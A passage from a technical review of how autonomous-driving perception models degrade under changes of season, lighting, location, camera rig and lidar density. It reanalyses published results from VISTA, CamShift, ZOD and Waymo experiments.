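| Summer to fall | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Fall to spring | 84.6% |
| Rural to urban and day to night | 28.6% |
| Spring to summer and day to night | 81.0% |

Mallak and Maalouf conclude that scene and time of day are the biggest causes of failure and that the effects of different factors don't simply add up. Moving to town at night lowers performance slightly less than either change alone, while combining a change of season with nightfall is especially harmful.

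### The ranking depends on the model

The averages for scene and time are equal, but they combine opposite results. *Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf et al., 2023) and *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi et al., 2026) tested other models in VISTA under nearly the same conditions. All the models below were trained on dry rural summer days and scored 100 in those conditions, so each figure is the number of points lost.

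| Model | Rural to urban | Day to night | Summer to snowy winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no pretrained features | 45 | 70 | 86 |
| Features from inside a vision transformer (I-ViT) | 23 | 20 | 12 |
| Drive Anywhere (BLIP-2 features) | 38 | 11 | 4 |
| Stochastic Patch Selection (BLIP-2 features) | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| BLIP-2 model of Mallak and Maalouf | 39.4 | 7.9 | 0.9 |

Snow is the worst change for the network without pretrained features and the mildest for the others. An engineer working on that network should start with snow and night. For the last three models, moving to town is the worst change. Stochastic Patch Selection, which hides a random half of the image patches during training, loses 18 points in town, while Drive Anywhere loses 38. Both trained in the same conditions, so the loss from moving to town also depends on how the model learned to use its images.

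Training conditions also affect the results. The 2021 tests by Amini and colleagues used recordings from both day and night. The camera model that copied human steering crashed in 8.0% of daytime episodes and 0.8% of night ones, so night cannot be inherently harder for every camera-based model, at least on the roads they recorded.

### Different labels may mean different roads

Mallak and Maalouf used the same route lists and random seeds for all the models within each comparison, which makes comparisons between models fair. The urban day and urban night roads still differ, because VISTA takes each from a different recording. Wang, Maalouf and colleagues report that their version drew on only about two hours of driving to cover all times of day, seasons, scenes and weather. With so little data, one awkward bend could influence the score for a whole condition.

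*Drive Anywhere* and *See Less, Drive Better* together report results for 13 models, and 12 of them drive better in town in the rain than on a dry day. In the rain, Drive Anywhere's score rises from 62 to 81, and that of Mallak and Maalouf's BLIP-2 model rises from 60.6 to 80.7. Rain is unlikely to make steering that much easier, so the dry daytime recording probably contains a harder street.

This also casts doubt on the −32.1-point interaction between scene and time in the four-cell example. Mallak and Maalouf proposed city lighting as the cause, but that can't explain why daytime rain helps about as much as night does. A hard street in the dry daytime recording would explain both improvements. The arithmetic is still correct, but the "scene" factor may include the difficulty of one particular road.

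Adding urban day drives to the training data raised the score on urban days with animals from 63.6 to 87.5, so the street is drivable. The gain may come from training on towns in general or on that street in particular.

Running a lidar-based model on the same recordings is one way to check whether the roads are equally hard, since darkness hardly affects lidar. Amini and colleagues' lidar model that copied human steering crashed in 66.4% of day episodes and 65.6% of night ones, which suggests that their day and night roads were about equally hard. It crashed about twice as often in town as in the country (66.8% against 33.0%), so the change from country to town was partly a change to harder roads.

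Two factors besides the labelled condition can affect a result. In *Drive Anywhere* and *See Less, Drive Better*, every changed condition with cars also uses types of car that were absent from training, so a "day to night" test with cars changes the cars as well as the lighting. The second factor is a flaw in the simulator, VISTA, which leaves black areas in the image when the car strays far from the centre of its lane because it has no recorded pixels to show there. Wang, Maalouf and colleagues found that their model had learned to use this darkness as a cue. At night the whole image is dark, so the cue could mislead a model trained by day, and some of the drop in performance at night might not occur on a real road.

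### What the averages mix together

The other problem is that the averages cover different conditions. With BLIP-2 features, the average score rises from 87.6 after two changes to 89.8 after three, which Mallak and Maalouf cite as evidence of interaction. But dry urban daytime, the hardest setting for this model, appears once among the five conditions with one change, once among the seven with two, and not at all among the three with three. Without it, the averages for one, two and three changes are 96.1, 91.6 and 89.8 (calculated here from the published scores), so the score no longer rises after the third change.

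The claim that training in winter snow gives the best protection against single changes has a similar weakness. The winter-trained model averages 98.0 after one change, compared with 65.5 for the summer-trained model. But of the 16 listed conditions, only a snowy winter day with animals differs from a snowy winter day with cars by a single factor. For the summer-trained model, the single changes include night and town. If both models were tested on these conditions, the winter-trained model's score comes from one of the mildest changes, while the summer-trained model's average includes the hardest.

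The published average for rain probably comes from a single score. None of the listed conditions is both rural and rainy, so rain can be the only change only for a model that has already trained in town. Mallak and Maalouf name one such model. It scored 93.1 in urban rain, and its shortfall from 100, 6.9, matches the published average.

Mixing models also explains much of the gap between the 85% loss from fall to spring and the 15% loss from summer to spring. The summer figure can include several models with pretrained features, while the only fall-trained model that Mallak and Maalouf name had no such features and learned from a single recorded drive. The two figures therefore differ in models and amount of data as well as season.

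The 85% loss still needs an explanation. Scarce data alone does not account for it, because the fall-trained model averaged 51.5 over all changed conditions, close to the 52.4 of a transformer trained on five summer drives. The spring recordings are not hard in general either, since Drive Anywhere scored 96 in spring. Mallak and Maalouf attribute the loss to a sharp change in texture and light between the seasons. The cause could equally be that the single fall drive looked unlike the spring road, or that this training run turned out badly. Training again on a second fall drive would help decide between these explanations.

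The 81% loss for spring to summer with nightfall has the same problem. The only spring-trained model named is a plain transformer trained on five drives, without pretrained features. The convolutional network in *Drive Anywhere* lost 70% from night alone. Most of the 81% could therefore be the usual effect of night on a model of this kind, with little or no interaction with the season. Testing this would require the spring-trained model's scores for summer days and spring nights.

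The advantage of pretrained features is the best-supported finding. Models with these features were tested on the same conditions, routes and seeds as the plain transformer, and they scored at least 20 points higher at every number of changes. The order of the factors is much less certain.

### Closed-loop tests with fewer factors

Other recent closed-loop tests vary fewer conditions but sometimes control them better. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* compares five models on ten matched Bench2Drive routes, with clean images and with heavy random noise. This isolates a single change, but ten routes is a small sample and artificial noise only roughly approximates bad weather.

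*LANTERN* (2026), a benchmark for cars that receive warnings from other vehicles, has 120 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same town, weather and light, so the environment can't distort a comparison between them. But each pair has only one of the five weather and light settings, so comparing dusk with a clear day would again mean comparing different routes.

*Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) tests whether information from a thermal camera helps a camera-based driving model in poor visibility. In heavy fog in its training town, the model completed 52.4% of its drives without the thermal information and 96.5% with it. The tests cover two towns, each in fog and in night glare. They include no clear-weather run, so they don't measure how much the fog itself lowered the completion rate.

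Factors other than weather and place also combine. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) examined simulated failures of Apollo, a complete driving system, and found that they rarely came from one extreme value, such as very little time before a collision. They came more often from particular combinations of distance and relative speed.

Bench2Drive could support a better factorial study. *BLUE* (2026) reports that it has 220 routes covering 44 traffic situations, 23 weather conditions and 12 towns. The routes can include only a small fraction of the 12,144 possible combinations, so a comparison of rainy routes with dry ones also reflects differences in location and traffic. But CARLA can change the weather on a route while keeping the road the same. Running all 220 routes once in clear daylight and once in daytime rain would take 440 drives per model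 and measure the effect of rain alone. Running them twice more at night, with and without rain, would measure the interaction between rain and darkness.

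## Changing only the sensor

A simulator that can change the weather on a fixed road can also change the car's cameras. The tester records one simulated drive and replays it with a different camera rig, keeping the streets, traffic and light the same. Real traffic never repeats exactly, so testers modify real recordings instead. For cameras, they can reconstruct a recorded scene with a neural network and render it from new camera positions. For lidar, they can delete some beams from a dense scan and run a detector on the rest. Replay gives the cleanest comparison, but only of simulated images. Re-rendering can start from real streets but adds image errors, and removing beams imitates only one of the differences between lidars.

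### Fourteen camera rigs in the same scenes

In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) filmed the same CARLA scenes with 14 camera rigs. Because CARLA's traffic can differ between runs, they recorded the path of every road user once and replayed those paths for each rig. Their benchmark has 115 scenes of 30 seconds each.

Six of the rigs form a controlled set on one SUV. The base rig has eight cameras, each with a 65° field of view, and each of the other five differs from it in only one property: the cameras' directions, positions, field of view (90°) or number (six or ten). The remaining eight rigs are modeled on plausible vehicles, from a sports car with four 120° cameras to a fire engine, so several properties change at once.

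The scenes are identical across rigs, but the objects to detect differ slightly because the labels depend on what the cameras can see. The ten-camera rig has 179,926 labelled objects and the six-camera rig has 159,907.

Bader and colleagues trained four camera-based detectors on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. BEVDet and BEVFusion estimate depth in the images and use it to place image features on a top-down map of the ground. Fast-BEV projects the images into a 3D grid, and PETR adds codes for 3D position to the image features. Their scores were low even on the rig they were trained on, with an average mAP of 16.3 for BEVFusion, the best detector, and 9.0 for Fast-BEV. When the field of view changed, BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR lost almost all of their mAP.

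Geometry may explain much of that collapse. All the images have the same number of pixels, so an object near the centre of a 90° image looks 64% as large as in a 65° image. A detector that had learned to judge distance from apparent size in 65° images would place a car 20 m away at 31 m in a 90° image. The wider field of view also leaves fewer pixels on each object, and this test can't separate the two effects.

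### A distance between rigs, and its units

Bader and colleagues also wanted to predict the loss from the rigs' specifications alone. For a camera in rig A and a camera in rig B, they define a cost C:

C = λt × distance between the cameras + λr × angle between their orientations + λf × difference in field of view

They pair the cameras of the two rigs so that the total cost is as low as possible, and average C over the pairs. If the rigs have NA and NB cameras:

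- rig distance = α × average C + (1 − α) × |NA − NB| / max(NA, NB)
- predicted loss = K × rig distance

The predicted loss is the inference gap divided by the source score. Bader and colleagues fitted the weights λ, α and K to the controlled family, separately for each detector. Since λt was largest for BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR, they concluded that differences in camera position are the main cause of loss, followed by rotation and then field of view.

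That conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula uses raw differences and its weights multiply quantities in different units. In a companion measure of how varied a single rig is, Bader and colleagues divide angles by π and fields of view by 180, which implies radians for the angles and degrees for the fields of view. Positions in CARLA are in metres. λt is therefore a weight per metre, λr a weight per radian (about 57 degrees) and λf a weight per degree.

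The weights can't be compared between detectors either. The five fitted parameters determine only four coefficients, so doubling every λ and adjusting α and K gives the same predictions. Putting actual changes into the fitted formula is more informative. The last three rows below are this report's own calculations and apply the same change to every camera.

| | BEVDet | BEVFusion | PETR |
|---|---|---|---|
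| λt (position) | 2.43 | 2.18 | 2.28 |
| λr (rotation) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| λf (field of view) | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Predicted loss: 1 m displacement | 38% | 28% | 64% |
| Predicted loss: 10° rotation | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Predicted loss: field of view 25° wider | 89% | 90% | 76% |

The factor with the smallest weight reduces performance the most. Changing it from 65° to 90° harms all three detectors more than a metre of displacement does, which is consistent with their collapse in the test itself.

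Bader and colleagues also removed one term at a time from the formula and checked how well it still ranked the rigs outside the controlled family. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual orders agree and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Term removed | BEVDet | BEVFusion | PETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Position | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
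| Rotation | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Field of view | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

For BEVDet and BEVFusion, the formula needs the field-of-view term but not the position term. This is consistent with the fitted weights once the units are taken into account, although the two seem to conflict at first. Fast-BEV supports this explanation. Its fitted weights were all exactly 1.000, which suggests that the fitting routine never moved from its starting values. With equal weights, field-of-view differences of tens of degrees dominate position differences of a metre or two, and the correlation was only 0.10. It rose to 0.68 without the field-of-view term.

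PETR is the exception because its ranking depends almost entirely on position. It is still sensitive to field of view, since it also collapsed in the direct test. Outside the controlled family, field of view, position and vehicle change together, so the term for one can capture the effect of another. Removing a term therefore shows whether it is necessary for ranking these particular rigs, but not how much of the loss the factor causes.

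The tiny effect predicted for rotation is also doubtful. Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, tested models that draw a map of the car's surroundings from its camera images. Reducing the cameras' pitch by 10° lowered the IoU of one model, Cross View Transformers, by 17%. Their test differs from the prediction in task, model and kind of rotation. Pitch moves the horizon up or down in the image and so disturbs estimates of distance, whereas yaw only turns the view sideways. The formula of Bader and colleagues treats a degree of pitch the same as a degree of yaw.

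Klinghoffer and colleagues rendered one source rig and 35 variants in CARLA, with ten variants each for yaw, pitch and height, and five that change pitch and height together. With the joint variants, they could measure how pitch and height interact. They also trained a model on each variant, so they could measure both the training gap and the inference gap.

### Cameras half a metre lower

Embacher and colleagues studied a more ordinary change, from an SUV to a subcompact car. In CARLA, they mounted both camera rigs on the same simulated vehicle, so both record the same moments. The subcompact rig's cameras sit 50 cm lower than the SUV rig's. They are also 90 cm closer together from front to rear and 20 cm closer from side to side, so the test doesn't isolate height. Their dataset, CamShift, has 700 training scenes and 150 test scenes in other towns.

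The table gives mAP for six detectors. "High to low" means trained on the high cameras and tested on the low ones.

| Detector | High to high | High to low | Low to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 51.6 | 29.7 | 46.1 |
| PETR | 46.8 | 14.9 | 43.6 |
| StreamPETR | 57.5 | 17.3 | 52.7 |
| BEVDet | 44.2 | 29.4 | 41.9 |
| BEVFormer-S | 59.5 | 48.8 | 56.6 |
| BEVFormer | 63.3 | 50.8 | 61.1 |
| Mean | 53.8 | 31.8 | 50.3 |

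Embacher and colleagues report an average loss of 18.5 points, which is the training gap (the last column minus the middle one). The inference gap is 3.5 points larger, at 22.0, because other cars block more of a low camera's view, which makes detection harder even for a detector trained on low cameras.

A small change in camera height can cause a large error in estimated distance. If a camera is lowered from 1.6 m above a flat road to 1.1 m, the wheels of a car 11 m away appear as far below the horizon as wheels 16 m away did before. A detector that still assumed the old height would place the car 5 m too far away, beyond even the most lenient nuScenes threshold of 4 m. The measured errors are consistent with this explanation. PETR's average position error on the low cameras is 0.74 m when it is trained on them and 1.25 m when it is trained on the high ones.

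The loss also depends heavily on the detector. With the same scenes and rigs, the training gap is 35.4 points for StreamPETR and 7.8 for BEVFormer-S. Embacher and colleagues attribute BEVFormer's advantage to its fixed grid of points on the ground, which it projects into whatever cameras are present. DETR3D, PETR and StreamPETR instead adjust their estimates of each object's position step by step, and those steps seem to adapt to the training rig. If a car maker changed vehicle and city together, the change of sensor could therefore account for most of one detector's loss and little of another's.

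CamShift also offers a rough check on the formula of Bader and colleagues. If the rig shrinks evenly around its centre, each camera moves by about 0.68 m. The fitted formula then predicts an inference gap of 26% for BEVDet and 44% for PETR, while the actual figures are 33% and 68%. The formula ranks the two models correctly but underestimates both losses.

### Re-rendering the training data

If the viewpoint causes the loss, images from the right viewpoint should repair it. Embacher and colleagues tested this on CamShift:

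1. For each SUV sequence, train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns the colour and density at every point of a scene and can then produce an image from any position. Moving vehicles need separate treatment, which relies on their labelled 3D boxes.
2. Render the original views and compare them with the original images. If the quality is too poor, stop.
3. Render the scene from the positions of the low cameras.
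4. Train the detector on these images with the labels from the original recording, and test it on the real output of the low cameras, which in this case means CARLA's own images.

Step 1 takes about 1.5 hours per scene, or roughly 1,040 hours for all 700 training scenes one after another.

Re-rendering reduced the average training gap from 18.5 to 7.8 points. On the low cameras, PETR's score rose from 14.9 to 35.1 and StreamPETR's from 17.3 to 44.8, but BEVDet's rose only from 29.4 to 29.5.

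A control experiment rules out the explanation that BEVDet's result alone would suggest, namely that the viewpoint hardly matters to it and its 12.5-point loss has some other cause. Embacher and colleagues also rendered the SUV scenes from their original camera positions, trained detectors on those images and tested them on the original ones. Because the viewpoint is the same in training and testing, any loss comes from rendering. The losses below were calculated for this report from their scores.

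| Detector | Loss from the wrong viewpoint | Loss left after re-rendering | Loss from rendering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 16.4 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| PETR | 28.7 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| StreamPETR | 35.4 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| BEVDet | 12.5 | 12.4 | 19.6 |
| BEVFormer-S | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| BEVFormer | 10.3 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Mean | 18.5 | 7.8 | 7.1 |

BEVDet's score on the SUV images falls from 44.2 to 24.6 when it trains on rendered versions of the same views. Rendering alone lowers its score more than the change of rig did, and could easily cancel the benefit of the correct viewpoint. Yet BEVDet scores 38.3 when both its training and test images are rendered, so it can learn from rendered images, but much of what it learns does not transfer to the originals. Perhaps its depth estimates rely on fine image detail that the renderer alters, though that is a guess.

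Most of the average 7.8-point loss left after re-rendering could be rendering error, since rendering alone causes a 7.1-point loss in the control, where the viewpoint doesn't change. The two figures can't simply be subtracted, because image quality is worse in the new views, which score 0.224 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference where lower is better, compared with 0.162 for the original views. For DETR3D, the loss left after re-rendering is even smaller than the loss in the control.

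Training BEVDet on rendered high views and testing it on the low cameras would help separate the effects of viewpoint and rendering. Scores on the low cameras already exist for training on original low views (41.9), original high views (29.4) and rendered low views (29.5). If the losses from viewpoint and rendering add up, the new score would be 29.4 + 29.5 − 41.9 = 17.0, and training on the correct viewpoint would raise the score by 12.5 points with rendered images too. A score near 29 would mean that the viewpoint no longer matters once the training images are rendered.

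An earlier attempt by Klinghoffer and colleagues recovered less. They trained on real recordings converted to the target viewpoint and regained on average 14.7% of the IoU otherwise lost on new rigs. They had to evaluate on synthetic images to cover many different rigs, so the change from real to synthetic images may have affected the result. In CamShift, where both the original and the test images came from CARLA, re-rendering recovered 58% of the training gap.

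### Real images against rendered ones

Rendering errors are a more serious problem with real recordings. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, by Lindström, Hess and colleagues, compared real nuScenes images with NeRF-rendered versions of the same views. It left out night scenes and heavy rain, which the renderer couldn't handle. It tested three object detectors from 2021 and 2022, all trained only on real images.

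| Detector | Real images | Rendered images | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% |

The detectors lose 9 to 19 points in this test even though the sensor is unchanged. That is as much as some detectors in CamShift lose when the whole rig changes. Anyone who compared real images from the old rig with rendered images from the new one would wrongly attribute this entire loss to the sensor.

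To separate rendering error from the effect of the viewpoint, the tester runs the detector on real images, on rendered images from the original positions, and on rendered images from the new positions. The drop in performance from the first set to the second measures rendering error, and the drop from the second to the third comes closer to the effect of the viewpoint. Lindström and colleagues did this for a car shifted 2 m sideways, on a smaller set of scenes. They had first fine-tuned the detectors on images with simulated NeRF errors, which makes the detectors less sensitive to rendering.

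| Detector | Real, original position | Rendered, original position | Rendered, 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 30.9 | 23.3 | 16.5 |
| PETR | 35.5 | 27.5 | 22.2 |
| BEVFormer | 35.6 | 32.3 | 26.9 |

PETR loses 13.3 points in total, 8.0 of them before the viewpoint moves. The remaining 5.3 points reflect more than the change in viewpoint, because the rendering also gets worse with the shift. FID, a statistical measure of how far rendered images differ from real ones, rises from 52 to 96. The view from 2 m to the side may also be harder in itself, for example because a parked car blocks more of it. Lindström and colleagues stress that they can't fully separate these causes, since no real images exist from the shifted position.

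Retraining can show whether poor rendering fully explains a low score. MapTRv2, a model that draws lane lines and road edges from camera images, scored only 5.2 mAP on rendered views turned by 90° in areas where it had not trained. Its training data included some rendered images, but none from turned cameras. After Lindström and colleagues added turned views to the training data, it scored 17.3 on the same test images. Image quality therefore can't have been the only problem, and much of the original loss came from a viewpoint that was rare in the training data.

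LPIPS and FID were better predictors of the agreement between BEVFormer's detections on real and rendered images (correlations of about −0.66) than the more traditional PSNR and SSIM (about 0.5), which compare pixels and local structure. A renderer chosen for its PSNR could therefore be poorly suited to testing detectors. Embacher and colleagues expect further progress from Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many small translucent blobs instead of a neural field. Better images should reduce the rendering loss, but a tester would still have to measure it for each detector.

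### Thinning a lidar scan

The experiment is simpler with lidar because a tester can delete beams from a scan without rendering anything. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduced KITTI's 64-line scans to 32 and 16 lines and tested nine detectors on them. The table gives the AP for cars of one detector, PV-RCNN, which combines individual lidar points with voxels, the small blocks into which many detectors divide space. The last row adds a real change of dataset, from Waymo to nuScenes.

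| Test | Trained on full source scans | Trained on randomly thinned source scans | Trained on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, 32 lines | 77.6 | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| KITTI, 16 lines | 54.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 20.4 | 24.0 | 37.9 |

Halving the number of lines produces a training gap of only 3.8 points, while quartering it produces a gap of 18.6. The gap is larger for pedestrians because so few lidar points fall on them. At 16 lines, PV-RCNN scores 27.1 for pedestrians, compared with 53.1 when trained on 16-line scans.

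In the reverse test, all nine detectors were trained on 16-line scans and scored higher on 64-line scans than on 16-line ones. Their inference gap is negative, as it was for the nuScenes-trained PointRCNN on Waymo.

Eskandar and colleagues suggest that the loss arises partly because fewer beams leave more voxels empty. To test this, they made the voxels taller, so that each was less likely to be empty. Scores improved by 3 to 7 points on 16-line scans and stayed fairly stable on full scans.

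The middle column of the table shows results for training with thinned scans. Eskandar and colleagues halved the number of lines in 30% of the training scans and quartered it in another 20%. On 16-line KITTI, this closed 94% of the gap to a detector trained on the target data. They point out that the thinning exactly matches the target in this case, which explains why it works so well. From Waymo to nuScenes, the same method closed only 21% of the gap. The two datasets' lidars differ in vertical field of view as well as beam count, and the cities differ too, so the remaining 79% combines other sensor effects with effects of location.

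### Beam density alongside other changes

In *An Investigation of Beam Density on LiDAR Object Detection Performance*, Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger (2025) argue that thinning one dataset in isolation can mislead, because a new lidar usually comes with a new vehicle and new roads. They thinned the 128-beam scans of the Zenseact Open Dataset (ZOD), recorded in 15 European countries, to 64 and 32 beams. They trained the detector PV-RCNN++ on each version and tested it on ZOD and on two private German datasets.

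On ZOD alone, the detector trained on 128 beams falls from 68.7 AP to 50.4 when the test scans have 32 beams, an inference gap of 18.3 points. A detector trained on 32 beams reaches only 55.7 AP on the same 32-beam scans, so the training gap is 5.3 points. The other 13.0 AP points reflect how much harder the task is with fewer lidar returns from each car.

The next table shows the effect of training density when the target has 32 beams. "Rooftop" is one of the German datasets, from a car with a real 32-beam lidar. The strict threshold is an IoU of 0.7 and the loose one is 0.4.

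| Beams in ZOD training scans | ZOD, 32 beams, IoU 0.7 | ZOD, 32 beams, IoU 0.4 | Rooftop, IoU 0.7 | Rooftop, IoU 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 37.9 | 73.3 |
| 64 | 53.3 | 68.4 | 36.1 | 74.9 |
| 128 | 50.4 | 68.2 | 33.3 | 76.6 |

When only the beam count changes, training on 32 beams is best at both thresholds. On Rooftop, it is best at the strict threshold, by 4.6 points over 128 beams, but worst at the loose one, by 3.3 points. Training on dense scans seems to help the detector find cars on unfamiliar roads but make its boxes less accurate.

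Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger conclude that dense training data is better whatever the target. This holds only for the looser score, which they prefer because other methods can often correct errors in box size. Score differences of two or three points may also be unreliable, because Rooftop lacks labels for some distant cars with only a few lidar points, and detections of those cars count as false alarms.

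The loss from testing on fewer beams looks more stable, at least for detectors trained on dense scans. A detector trained on the other German dataset, which comes from a truck with a 128-beam lidar, scores 57.6 on full ZOD scans and 39.7 on 32-beam ones. It loses 17.9 points, almost the same as the 18.3 lost by the ZOD-trained detector, even though its vehicle and roads also differ between training and testing.

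Changing the sensor affects a detector trained on Rooftop's sparse scans differently, and whether the change helps or hurts depends on the scoring threshold. Reducing ZOD's test scans from 128 beams to 32 raises the detector's score at the strict threshold from 22.4 to 25.1 but lowers it at the loose threshold from 73.0 to 60.5.

### What thinning leaves out

A thinned scan differs from the scan a cheaper lidar would have produced. ZOD's main lidar records 3,270 points per beam and Rooftop's records 1,800. With 32 beams, a thinned ZOD scan would have about 105,000 points and a real Rooftop scan about 58,000. Thinning matches the number of beams but leaves 1.8 times as many points, spaced closer together along each line. It also keeps the original mounting height and can't widen the vertical field of view.

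Other differences come from the physics of the laser pulses. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, studied which of these a lidar simulator must reproduce. They built digital copies of recorded scenes, simulated the lidar in them, and ran the same driving software on the simulated and real scans. They then corrected the simulated scan in one respect at a time, often by copying points from the real one, and measured how far the software's outputs still differed. They examined several effects:

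- Some pulses never return, because the target is distant, dark or at a shallow angle to the beam.
- A pulse can bounce off several surfaces and produce more than one point.
- Exhaust, fog or a very reflective surface can create points where there is no object.
- A full turn of the scanner takes about 100 milliseconds. A car travelling at 30 m/s moves 3 m in that time, so its shape in the scan is stretched or compressed.

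Manivasagam and colleagues found that motion blur, multiple echoes, the reflectivity of materials and the exact shapes of other road users all matter. They also found that detection precision and recall only weakly predict how much the planned path will differ, so a sensor change that barely affects a detector's score could still change how the car drives.

A thinned recording of real traffic contains real echoes and motion blur, but they come from the dense lidar. This matters when the sensors differ in pulse strength. In the equation used by Manivasagam and colleagues, the power returned by a target of fixed cross-section falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object twice as far away returns a sixteenth as much. A lidar with weaker pulses loses distant objects first, whereas thinning removes the same share of beams at every distance. To capture such differences, Richter and colleagues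 mounted two real lidars on one car.

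## Using paired recordings and splits of one fleet's data

Two lidars on the same car record the same streets, traffic and weather at the same moment, so any consistent difference between a detector's scores on their data must come from the lidars. Splitting one fleet's data by city or weather instead keeps the vehicles, sensors and labelling rules the same. Paired recordings give better control but require a specially equipped car. A split uses only data the fleet already has, but two cities, or a wet week and a dry one, always differ in more than one way.

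### Two lidars on one roof

Richter and colleagues mounted high-resolution 64-beam lidars and low-resolution 32-beam lidars on the roof of a car and drove it 7,800 km through 33 cities in six European countries, by day and night and in good and bad weather. The drives produced about 13,100 frames with 432,000 labelled objects. The team trained two versions of PIXOR, a detector that searches a top-down view of the lidar points, using data from a different type of lidar for each. They started both versions from the same random weights and tested each on both types of lidar.

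The published scores are all relative to high-resolution training with low-resolution testing, which is set to 1.00 in the table. The numbers in brackets show how many lidar points an object needs, on average, before the detector finds it half the time.

| | Tested on high resolution | Tested on low resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on high resolution | 1.25 (62 points) | 1.00 (98 points) |
| Trained on low resolution | 1.17 (72 points) | 1.06 (70 points) |

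The detector trained on high-resolution lidar loses 0.25 when it moves to the low-resolution lidar, which is the inference gap. Training on the low-resolution lidar instead would recover 0.06, the training gap. The remaining 0.19 persists even when the training and test lidars match, so poorer input causes 76% of the loss and mismatch with the training sensor causes 24%.

The bottom row can be used to check that division. The detector trained on low resolution scores 0.11 higher on the better lidar, even though it never trained with it, because the better input outweighs the mismatch. Averaged over both detectors, the better lidar adds 0.18 and a matching training sensor adds 0.07, so they account for 72% and 28% of the 0.25 difference. The thinned ZOD scans gave nearly the same result, with mismatch causing 5.3 of the 18.3 points lost (29%).

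With matched training, an object needs about as many points on either lidar (62 and 70), so most of the 0.19 probably arises because the cheaper lidar returns fewer points from each object. Mismatched training raises the number needed from 70 to 98. Richter and colleagues also mapped the scores around the car and found that the inference gap was largest where the high-resolution lidars returned the most extra points, while the training gap was about the same everywhere.

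That map also shows that coverage is uneven. The two types of lidar alternate around the roof, so some areas are covered by two high-resolution lidars but only one low-resolution lidar. Part of the 0.19 may come from this unevenness or from the lidars' different fields of view. The study also reports only one training run per lidar and no margins of error. A difference as small as 0.06 could partly be luck in training, so the mismatch share can't be stated more precisely than "about a quarter".

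### Rain in one fleet's recordings

Richter and colleagues mention that their first weather tests gave results much like those of the sensor tests, but give no figures. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) provide some in *SPG*, using Waymo's public data. They took the lidar detector PointPillars, trained mainly on dry recordings from California and Arizona, and tested it on recordings from Kirkland, near Seattle, nearly all of which are rainy. To separate the effect of rain from that of location, they also tested it on the few dry frames from Kirkland.

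| Test recordings | Missing lidar points per frame | Points per vehicle | AP for vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and Arizona, 99.5% dry | 23,000 | 306 | 56.5 |
| Kirkland, dry | 25,100 | 304 | 56.0 |
| Kirkland, rain | 42,800 | 222 | 34.7 |

Of the 21.8 AP points lost, the change of place accounts for 0.56 and rain for 21.24, or 97%. These are the single-change effect of place and the last-change effect of rain. The test data contains only about 200 frames of the fourth combination, rain in California and Arizona, so the interaction between rain and place is unknown.

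The figure for place is also uncertain. Only about 2% of Kirkland's 19,730 frames are dry, roughly two short drives. Xu and colleagues report 56.5 for PointPillars in California and Arizona in one table and 57.3 in another, a difference larger than the supposed effect of place. The lidar measurements are better evidence. Vehicles at the same distance return similar numbers of points in both dry sets, and fewer in the rain. Xu and colleagues also found no significant difference in vehicle size between the two areas. Rain is very likely the main cause, but the data can't establish a share as exact as 97%.

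As with the two lidars, the loss could come from poorer input or from a mismatch with dry training data. Xu and colleagues deleted a random 17% of the points during training, to match the number in rainy scans. AP in Kirkland rose only from 34.7 to 35.5. They attribute the small gain to the fact that rain removes points in irregular patches.

Eskandar and colleagues tested for mismatch more directly by training nine detectors twice, once on Waymo's main dataset and once on Kirkland's rainy recordings. In Kirkland, the versions trained in clear weather did about as well as those trained in rain, or better, so the training gap is close to zero or negative. They conclude that rainy scans are hard to interpret whatever the training data.

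The comparison is unequal, though, because even the fifth of Waymo's data that was used contains about 940,000 labelled cars and 440,000 pedestrians, compared with 312,000 cars and 21,000 pedestrians in Kirkland. The advantage of clear-weather training was greatest for pedestrians, where the difference in data is also greatest. A more convincing result is that adding the rainy recordings to the clear ones lowered PV-RCNN's score in Kirkland from 55.5 to 54.2 for vehicles and from 22.2 to 21.3 for pedestrians. If mismatch caused much of the loss, those recordings should have helped.

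Xu and colleagues' own remedy shows why a successful repair does not prove what caused the failure. Their network, SPG, fills in missing points on objects before detection. It raised PointPillars' AP by 6.9 points in rainy Kirkland, but also by 5.2 points in dry California and Arizona, so the gap between the two shrank by only 1.7 points, from 22.6 to 20.9.

### New streets and new cities

"Place" can mean a street or a whole city that the model hasn't seen. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu et al., 2023) separated the two for online mapping, in which a model draws lane dividers, road edges and crossings from current sensor data. In the standard nuScenes split, 85.5% of test samples lie within 5 m of a training sample, compared with 41.9% in Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities.

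Lilja and colleagues made two new kinds of split for each dataset. One keeps all the cities in both training and test data but separates the streets, with similar mixes of neighbourhood types on both sides. The other tests on cities or districts that are absent from training. These are the mAP scores of MapTRv2:

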